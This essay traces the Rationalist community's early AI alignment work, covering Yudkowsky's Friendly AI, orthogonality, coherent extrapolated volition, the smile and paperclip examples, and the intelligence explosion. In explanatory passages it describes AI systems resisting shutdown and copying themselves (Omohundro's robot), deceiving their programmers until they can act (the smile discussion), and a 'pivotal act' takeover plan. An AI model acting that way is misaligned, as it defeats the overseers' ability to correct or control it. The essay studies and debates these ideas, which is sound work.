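# The Rationalist community's early work on AI alignment and its place in public attention to AI risk

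## The people, the institute and the forums

The Rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members study errors in human reasoning and try to make fewer of them. Outsiders often know them better for their belief that an artificial intelligence much cleverer than people would probably be dangerous whoever built it. That belief is older than the blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI born in 1979, had been working on it since 2000 at a small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Researchers now use the word "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An early version of that work began as an argument among Yudkowsky, his colleagues and the readers of a few mailing lists.

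In this argument, a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science and law. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe as long as the survivors could rebuild.

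Misuse and loss of control are different ways for an AI system to do harm. In misuse, a person intends the harm and the system helps, as when a chatbot gives a criminal code to break into a hospital's computers. In loss of control, the system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop it. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave an early example, a robot built to pursue a goal. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program these behaviours in. The robot would resist being turned off, for example, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal.

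### The mailing lists and the plan to build AI quickly

Yudkowsky never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and he met many of his intellectual companions online. One meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, whose subscribers were mostly transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In September 1998, members of the list debated whether ordinary people could understand minds greater than their own (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The participants included the economist Robin Hanson and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the word "singularity" for the arrival of such minds. Yudkowsky also contributed, a week after turning 19.

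On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced a very long document to the same list. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and explained how to bring it about by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again, until it passed human ability. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and their money and computers would speed the work. A new nonprofit would pay for the prototype and the final project.

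Yudkowsky wanted speed because he feared that molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, might soon make possible a war that killed everyone. He wanted a greater-than-human mind to exist before then, with enough power to prevent the catastrophe. The first fear in this history was therefore much closer to people misusing a powerful technology than to loss of control, and AI was the remedy. Yudkowsky even advised supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade the rules if they passed, with Australia or China as possible refuges for the project. The institute now campaigns for an international halt.

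A second mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), opened on 6 February 2000 for discussion of superintelligent AI and existential risk. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute described the Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs in its own short history.

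### When the aim changed

The institute set out to speed up AI and turned to the risks in 2000 or 2001, rather than in 2005 as short histories tend to say.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of several autobiographical essays on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that from 1996 to 2000 he planned to bring about a superintelligence of any kind as fast as possible. He believed that a mind so much wiser than people would see what was right and do it. He began to doubt this in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering what would follow if there were nothing "right" for the machine to discover. He reasoned that some people would still prefer that it not kill them, including Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky did not want to taint their cooperation by ignoring Atkins's wishes, so he began to work out how programmers might write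 a morality into a machine as a fallback.

Documents from the time fit this account. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it changes itself. In September 2000 he broke off from a technical paper on AI design to write a small companion piece on the subject. When he announced the result to the Extropians in April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, the companion had reached 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the paper. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), is a book-length text on how to give such an AI benevolent goals.

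In 2001, the Singularity Institute still intended to design and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky described this as its long-term purpose in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's news page that year. He later admitted that he had treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely case, and had intended to start coding as soon as there was enough money.

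The harder break came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay he later posted on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky describes realising that he had to stop and say that he was not ready and did not yet know how to do this. His website calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". By May 2004 the institute was presenting itself to SL4 as a nonprofit for "humane AI research" in *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a bulletin sent out by its executive director, Emerson. In 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the short histories have probably mistaken this move for a change of mind.

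Yudkowsky wrote the autobiographical essays years later to teach readers a lesson from his mistakes, and his own account is the only evidence of his motives. The order of events is more certain because the notices and announcements are dated.

The institute was much slower to give up its ambition to build a superintelligence itself. Timelines Wiki records its successive statements of purpose, which are roughly as follows.

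| Period | Purpose stated by the institute |
| --- | --- |
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| From 2007 | Develop a safe and stable general AI that can modify itself |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, by research, publicity and advice, and build one only "as necessary" |

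### Why a community about reasoning took up AI

Rationalists use "rationality" to mean both coming to believe what is true (epistemic rationality) and acting to achieve one's goals (instrumental rationality). Neither has much to do with the rationalism of Descartes, who trusted reason above the senses. The Singularity Institute listed empiricism, or testing beliefs against reality, among its values.

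Their standard for good belief is Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing it. Suppose that one person in 100 has a disease, and that a test flags nine in ten of the people who have it and wrongly flags one in ten of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, it flags 9 of the 10 who are sick and 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged are sick, so someone with a positive result has about an 8 per cent chance of having the disease. Many people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this kind of systematic error a cognitive bias, and Rationalists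 treat correcting such errors as a skill that anyone can practise.

Yudkowsky was working on AI before he set out to build a community around rationality. On SL4, he grew exasperated with people who he thought could not reason clearly about AI. *History of Less Wrong* (Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues) reports that he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and withdrew to do research alone. When progress was slower than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills the research required, until there was a community that could find and train researchers without him. In April 2003 he told SL4 that he was already planning a book on rationality to attract talent.

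Yudkowsky also thought that people could not judge the danger from AI without first learning to reason better. He wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 academic collection, one about AI and the other about the cognitive biases that may distort people's judgement of global risks. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists both.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls believing as a child that people who warned about new technology were on the wrong side. In 1997 or 1998 he noticed that nanotechnology might wipe out intelligent life, but he did not re-examine the beliefs he had formed while he thought technology was safe. Instead, he found a new reason for his existing plan to develop AI at full speed. He did this even though he already knew that hypotheses must be testable and that rationalisation was forbidden.

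Yudkowsky was already convinced that AI was dangerous when he recruited and taught many of the people who later checked his reasoning, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than agreement from strangers would be. But the community did have dissenters near its centre, most notably Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky at length in late 2008 about how fast AI would advance.

### The blogs, the Summits and the money

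Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky were its principal contributors. Yudkowsky began a long series of essays there that readers call the Sequences, which start with evidence and belief, move on to bias, and end with the nature of minds and morality. In February 2009 he used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog where readers could publish their own essays, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences that April.

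LessWrong was never large. Deku-shrub and colleagues report that it peaked at more than 15,000 page views a day and was busiest from 2011 to 2013, after which many of its best-known writers left for blogs of their own. Still, many of the visiting fellows at the institute first heard of it through LessWrong. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010 to 2015, also introduced people to the institute, including at least four of its major donors in 2013.

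The institute also ran the Singularity Summit for a wider audience. This yearly conference was first held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and drew scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it was acquiring the event. The institute changed its name on 30 January 2013 and focused more narrowly on mathematical research on AI safety.

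In the *Plan* Yudkowsky expected to depend on a few rich supporters, ideally Silicon Valley millionaires, and he was right. Brian Atkins provided the startup money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the board of advisers. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched donations up to $125,000. These sums were small, and in November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than the most Thiel had offered to match. Donations in the millions came only later, from donors including the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which granted $7.7 million in 2020.

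That foundation came out of effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out from evidence how to do the most good with their money or careers. Effective altruists and rationalists had been in contact from early on. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, published the post *Singularity Summit* (2010) in June of that year, after its followers had asked several times for its view of the institute. Its writer knew the subject only from the two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar, but was interested in the community partly because so many of its members thought hard about how to do as much good as possible. In 2011 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed the matter with Tallinn, and Dario Amodei, who would later co-found the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call. Karnofsky published a long criticism of the institute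 on LessWrong in May 2012 and later co-founded Open Philanthropy.

The Rationalist community has no membership list. Many Rationalists are also effective altruists or transhumanists, others reject one or both labels, and people at the edge call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". Some former members say that parts of the community resemble a cult. Hanson helped start the movement but rejected much of its most famous argument. Claims about what "the Rationalists" thought of AI in the 2000s therefore usually describe the views of Yudkowsky and the handful of people who worked with him.

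## Friendly AI: the danger placed in the machine's goals

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected the danger to come from the goals a machine was given. A machine with no ill will towards anyone could do enormous harm if its makers gave it the wrong goal and it was very good at achieving goals. Dangerous machines in films usually have human motives, such as resentment of their makers or a desire for freedom or revenge. Yudkowsky traced these plots to the social instincts of the people who write them.

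### Minds without human instincts

Yudkowsky treated selfishness as an evolved trait. People look after themselves partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. The urges to hit back and to rebel against whoever is in charge have similar explanations. An engineered mind has no such ancestors, so it would not resent taking orders unless something in its design produced resentment. It might still protect itself as a means to some other goal, as Omohundro later argued.

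Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to power. He thought that people have an evolved tendency to abuse it, and that this is why so much of human ethics warns against acquiring too much. If an AI lacked that tendency, the warning might not apply. He therefore imagined a Friendly AI as an operating system for all the matter in human space, a "Sysop" that made it physically impossible to kill, harm or alter people without their permission. He chose such an extreme case because it is easier to see how much a machine's goals matter when one imagines it having more power.

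A machine might lack human kindness as well as human spite. Yudkowsky (2008) made this point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft dated August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. The rest of the map is also possible minds, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

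He took his explanation of why people are so alike from evolutionary biology. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes and half the population carries each one. Only 1 organism in 1,024 would then have all ten, so selection can hardly favour the trait until the genes are nearly universal. This is why people share the same complicated emotional machinery, and they stop noticing it because everyone they meet has it too.

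Yudkowsky also drew on a 1996 study by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said that God could be in many places at once, but when they answered questions about stories in which God acts, they treated God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. A separate group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp and made the same kind of mistake, though less strongly. The study is decent evidence that people picture machines as humanlike even when they know better, but it isn't evidence about how humanlike the machines will be.

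### A goal system that its makers could correct

*Creating Friendly AI* starts from a simple picture of how a mind pursues a goal. The system has a model of the world as it is and a description of the world as it should be. It predicts the result of each available action and takes the action with the best predicted result. In Yudkowsky's example, taking an action scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, so the system takes it. Any preparatory steps get their value from the result they lead to.

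He divided making such a system Friendly into three problems. "Content" means getting a particular decision right, "acquisition" means building a system that can learn what is right, and "structure" means building one that has the goal of learning it. He thought only structure was specific to Friendly AI. It was meant to let the system recover from its programmers' moral mistakes, which he considered nearly certain.

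A system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. If the goal is to cure diseases, the system would cure fewer with a different goal, so it would resist the change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that one of his first questions had been what would happen if the programmers didn't get the goal right on the first try. He wanted a goal that people could correct, and a system that would keep the goal correctable while rewriting its own code.

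One way to leave room for correction is to give an AI ultimate goals and let it work out the means. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, both ultimately want fewer deaths but fight over which side of the road to drive on. A programmer who hard-coded the Dexter position into a traffic-control AI might build in a mistake that the AI could never fix. If the AI's goal were fewer accidents, it could find out which side was safer.

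He wanted the design to have a wide margin of safety, like a bridge planned for ten times the expected traffic and for heavy trucks. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI staying stupid or believing something false. Ideally the design would also work even if nobody could read the AI's thoughts and the programmers had made basic philosophical errors. *Creating Friendly AI* presents a theory of how to meet these requirements, but there was no working system to test it on.

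### Two ways to get the goal wrong

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build the wrong thing, so nobody benefits even if it works. In a technical failure, the system doesn't work as they think it does, because they misunderstood their own code.

His example of a philosophical failure was an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system. The first communists predicted that communism would make workers happier and richer, but that prediction could be wrong. An AI programmed to make workers happier and richer could notice if communism was failing to do so, while one programmed to bring about communism would continue anyway.

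The reward button is an example of a technical failure. A programmer connects an AI to a button that users press when the AI pleases them, and expects it to keep pleasing them. But the AI pursues a higher value for the number that the button increases. Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful enough AI might fill the solar system with hardware for storing an ever larger number.

Neither failure requires a builder who means harm. People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He answered that the solar system would end up covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an. He added that well-meaning university researchers with plenty of venture capital would cause the same sort of disaster, and were far more likely to do it first. By 2004, then, misuse was no longer his main worry. He thought the builder's intentions would make no difference until somebody knew how to put them into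 a machine.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky used the name Giant Cheesecake Fallacy for the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it may have no motive to. He saw the same mistake in pessimists who say we should not build a superintelligence because it could wipe us out, and in optimists who say we should build one because it could cure every disease. Both leave out whether it would want to. The argument about goals is meant to address that question.

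1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. What people value is complex, with many parts that no short description covers.
3. A goal that leaves out some of those parts can be satisfied in ways that people would find disastrous.
4. A sufficiently capable system will satisfy the goal it has.

These premises imply only that an incomplete goal can lead to disaster. The argument that disaster is likely also assumes that the most effective ways of achieving an incomplete goal usually sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Yudkowsky believed this, and much of the disagreement with him is about whether it is true.

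In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim about intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis. In a short essay for Edge's collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky connects it to Hume's law, the principle that no set of facts alone implies what anyone ought to do. Until 2000 he had shared the common intuition that a truly intelligent being would see that a stupid or cruel goal was not worth pursuing. He later argued that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he prefers that people not die. Likewise, an AI that could rewrite its own motives would have no more reason to do so than he has to take the pill, whatever it had worked out about ethics.

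A better objection is that orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, while the danger depends on which ones people will build. Engineers don't pick designs at random, and they have good reason to look for ones that resemble human minds. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He told readers not to make predictions about "AIs" in general, hostile or helpful, and said that the task was to create one particular system that someone could justifiably expect to have good effects. Orthogonality therefore removes one reason to expect a friendly machine without giving any reason to expect a hostile one.

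For the complexity of human values, Yudkowsky offered a rough piece of mathematics. Suppose that everything a person cares about adds up to one function,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is a possible future and each term measures how well that future satisfies one human drive. (He did not think that minds really work this way, and 245 simply stands for "hundreds".) A programmer who writes ten commandments for an AI gives it, at best, ten rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀. The AI will go wrong wherever a copy differs from the original, and it will disregard U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ entirely.

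Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, accepted that machines would need to know a lot about human values but thought they could learn it. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he points out that people are good at learning what others value after a long time close to them, and argues that much more intelligent machines should manage it too. If so, nobody has to write out the 245 terms. Yudkowsky had already argued in the 2008 chapter that learning what people want is different from wanting it. In his view, the AI is the code its programmers write, so there is no separate AI to check that code against their intentions. Language models have since made Hibbard look right that machines can learn what people value, although people still disagree about how much of the problem that solves.

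To show what happens to values left out of a machine's goals, Yudkowsky used *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story whose robots protect people from death, pain and distress but disregard their liberty. Incomplete goals are also common in ordinary life. A sales target leaves out nearly everything that matters to customers, but companies with sales targets are mostly tolerable because customers leave, managers change the target and courts step in. The argument that incomplete goals are dangerous is much stronger for a system that nobody can correct, so it depends on how powerful the system becomes and how quickly.

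The claim that a capable system will satisfy its goal attracts the most varied criticism. Yudkowsky explained the claim by imagining a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but can predict the destination. Similarly, someone might have no idea how a superintelligence would act and still be confident about the outcome.

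The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that this treats intelligence as a single quantity of power. He argues that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent, in the everyday sense, than its earlier model GPT-3. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he adds that his argument requires only that this trend pass the human level at some point. This is a good answer to the complaint about a single scale but a weaker one to the point about experiments, because a system that has to wait for results may be slower and easier to stop than Yudkowsky imagined.

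Others doubt that a machine can have goals in the relevant sense unless it is conscious. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discuss whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win and conclude that the choice of word makes no difference. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that it does, because a machine that really wants things will behave differently from one that doesn't, and that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the former in much of their case without saying so. Stockfish shows that a program can beat anyone at chess without wanting to in any rich sense. But it never tries to win by acting outside the game, and the argument is about systems that would.

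### The smile example

The most detailed early dispute about machines' goals began with Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward a machine and human unhappiness would punish it. Hibbard thought of the outcome as a machine that loved people.

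In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky used the proposal as his main example of technical failure. While the machine is weak, it can only get more smiles by doing things that people like, so everyone concludes that the training has worked. But if its learned rule also accepts a tiny picture of a smiling face, it can fill the galaxy with those pictures once it is superintelligent and can build things atom by atom.

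In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish a smiley from a human face. He also thought Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming a machine clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to make a distinction that any child can make.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with deciding which of them counts. His example was a machine trained on three smiles, labeled positive, and several frowns, cats and vehicles, labeled negative. The machine is later shown a fourth human smile and a molecular smiley face. At least two rules fit the training data.

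| What the machine sees | Label in training | Rule A: living human smiles | Rule B: anything smile-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three human smiles | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| A fourth human smile | None | Positive | Positive |
| A molecular smiley face | None | Negative | Positive |

Nothing in the training data favours rule A, and the number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into positive and negative. The rule the machine learns depends on its built-in tendencies to generalise in one way rather than another, and these may not match what its makers had in mind. People reject the molecular smiley instantly because they know what they wanted the smiles for, but the labels don't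 include that information.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then sorts another 100 photographs correctly. But the Pentagon finds that the network does no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky warned that he could not trace the story to a source, so it should not be treated as evidence.

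Yudkowsky seems right that the contradiction Hibbard alleged is not one. A stamp collector can tell French stamps from German ones and still want both. But Hibbard could fairly complain that his proposal had been caricatured. He wanted machines to learn about happiness from faces, voices and body language together, and a molecular smiley face would fail most of those tests. More tests would not remove the underlying problem, though, since a superintelligence could produce things unlike anything in the training data, and some of them might pass. Experiments would be needed to show how often real learning systems settle on the unwanted rule, and neither man could run them in 2006.

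Even a perfect smile detector would not have satisfied Yudkowsky, because the machine could wire living faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard had revised the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then manufacture those expressions too. A commenter on his post pointed out that a machine that cared only about the total number of smiles would get almost nothing from pleasing its programmers early on, compared with what it could make later. Its main reason for behaving well would be to fool them until it could make those smiles.

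### Paperclips

The same argument is better known in the paperclip version that Bostrom popularized. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in passing in 2004. His example was Fred, an imaginary hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system but would still not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

The paperclip example illustrates orthogonality well. A machine could make paperclips with as much ingenuity as people bring to medicine or war. It would kill everyone without hating anyone, because people are made of atoms that it could use for paperclips.

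People often mistake the example for a forecast. It gives no reason to think that a company would build such a machine or that training would produce one by accident, and it rests on the assumption that the machine can overpower everyone who objects. It can also mislead people into thinking that the mistake is to choose a silly goal. Hibbard's smiling faces are a better example in that respect, because he chose a goal that sounded kind.

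### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky tried to work out what goal a superintelligence should have if any list of values would leave something out. His working answer in 2001 was that it should avoid causing anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to grant people's requests. By May 2004 he had a more ambitious answer, which he called the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind.

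Yudkowsky begins with a choice between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out volitions for the whole of humanity.

1. The AI models each person's mind in enough detail to predict how their views would change.
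2. It works out what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, had the character they wish they had, and had matured further in one another's company.
3. It estimates how far to trust the answer. "Spread" measures how unpredictable a person's volition is and "muddle" how far it contradicts itself. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.
4. It looks for wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's volitions agree strongly and few oppose them strongly.
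5. It acts on those wishes, beginning with what people would want to replace the AI's own program.

The part about character deals with wishes that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In truth he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred were the person he hopes to be, the plan would horrify him, so the murder is not part of his volition.

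Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, would be a poor reason to make people eat it now but a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they had. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

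Within two days, Yudkowsky decided that the weighting rules might make it too hard for humanity to agree on replacing the programmers' first version, and he moved most of them out of the starting design. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. The proposal described what he wanted but gave no method for building it.

### Whose wishes, and who agreed

The plan includes every human now alive but not chimpanzees, though humanity's volition could add them later. Yudkowsky chose this starting point by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing the first superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. Neither he nor they would want the other to build in their own doctrine, but each could sensibly advise the other to include everybody. Including everybody also gives rival groups less to fight over.

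Including everybody could give power to an unkind majority. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would be kind, even after all the improvements. The other 80 per cent might then agree to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, since the rule would do them no harm. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to design the program to prevent it. He said that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into the program, he would get at least three of them wrong.

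A correspondent asked why the AI could not follow each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky replied that a collective system can change into an individual one, but an individual system has no way to change the rules that divide people up, so the programmers' first attempt at those rules would be permanent. He also worried that a six-month-old infant's own volition might not include growing up. These points are reasonable, but they will not satisfy anyone who thinks some rights hold regardless of what the majority would want on reflection.

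Yudkowsky's safeguard was a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. It is hard to say how useful this would be, since someone from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000 out of horror at interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky expected even a very good future to shock people today. The programmers could also switch the AI off before the final decision and try again with a different starting point, such as an idealised human with a push towards altruism. He allowed them about three tries. Choosing among three options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and he reckoned that this was how much influence over the future the programmers would be taking for themselves.

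In 2004 the programmers Yudkowsky had in mind were his own. He described raising the money, finding the people, solving the technical problems and setting a superintelligence in motion before anyone else could build a careless one. When another correspondent asked why humanity should not solve its own problems, he told her to assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors. People on the SL4 mailing list could point out problems with the plan for free, but to argue about what humanity's volition would decide, they had to pay the institute $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

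The institute's team planned to build an AI and use it for a "pivotal act", one decisive step to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that nobody had asked for humanity's consent. In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and volunteers for PauseAI US, she calls the plan a coup and says that Yudkowsky has never reflected on whether it was acceptable to try to take over the world in this way. Shapira thinks the plan already contained enough consent, since the AI would do only what people would want, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer to success.

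Elmore is too harsh in saying that Yudkowsky never considered the question. In the 2004 essay, he repeatedly says that the programmers have no special right to decide, and he treats interfering with the AI once it is running as a way of taking over the world. But she is right that actual agreement has almost no place in the essay. The programmers could vote to stop the project and the Last Judge could veto it, but the public could do neither. People would vote directly only later, once they had become wise enough. Shapira suggests that Yudkowsky would have consulted more widely, but this is a guess, since the project never got that far.

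Yudkowsky had also set a stricter rule for ordinary life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere. Yudkowsky exempted the AI from this rule, arguing that a genie is not a human and needs different precautions. But humans would decide to switch the AI on, and the rule seems to apply to them.

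His defence was that humanity needed emergency first aid. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without asking, but the public is conscious and could refuse. Asking takes time, though, and a less careful group might finish building the machine first. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later essay on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, applies the same reasoning to any similar project today and treats two problems as unavoidable. The project's staff would probably be doing something that most of the world did not want, and if they waited for global agreement, someone else would build the machine before they did.

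## Why they expected only one chance: self-improvement and instrumental goals

Engineers usually learn from failures such as a collapsed bridge, but Yudkowsky thought nobody would learn from the first superintelligence with the wrong goal, because it would kill everyone. He expected an AI that could improve itself to go from harmless to unstoppable before people could react, and he expected almost any goal to give it a reason to resist correction. Others had proposed both ideas before him.

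### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described how this might happen. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

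In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

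Good was answering people who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person, since there are easier ways to make people. He guessed that if such a machine were possible, one that cost twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He gave little evidence for this. The guess matters because if doubling the cost produced only a slightly better machine, there would be no intelligence explosion.

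People who quote Good's statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention we need ever make tend to leave out his condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker Barrat includes the condition in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and reports that Good later changed his mind. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon. In notes for an award in 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by the machines.

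### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Good had said that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as an open question about returns on investment. He asked whether an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent would gain enough to keep improving itself.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006 new neutrons per neutron, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. The level rose this slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late. If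 the reactor had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium bricks would take the reactor past the threshold. Nobody can make this calculation for AI, so developers might cross a similar threshold without knowing where it was. Yudkowsky added that he did not mean the reactor as evidence about AI, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

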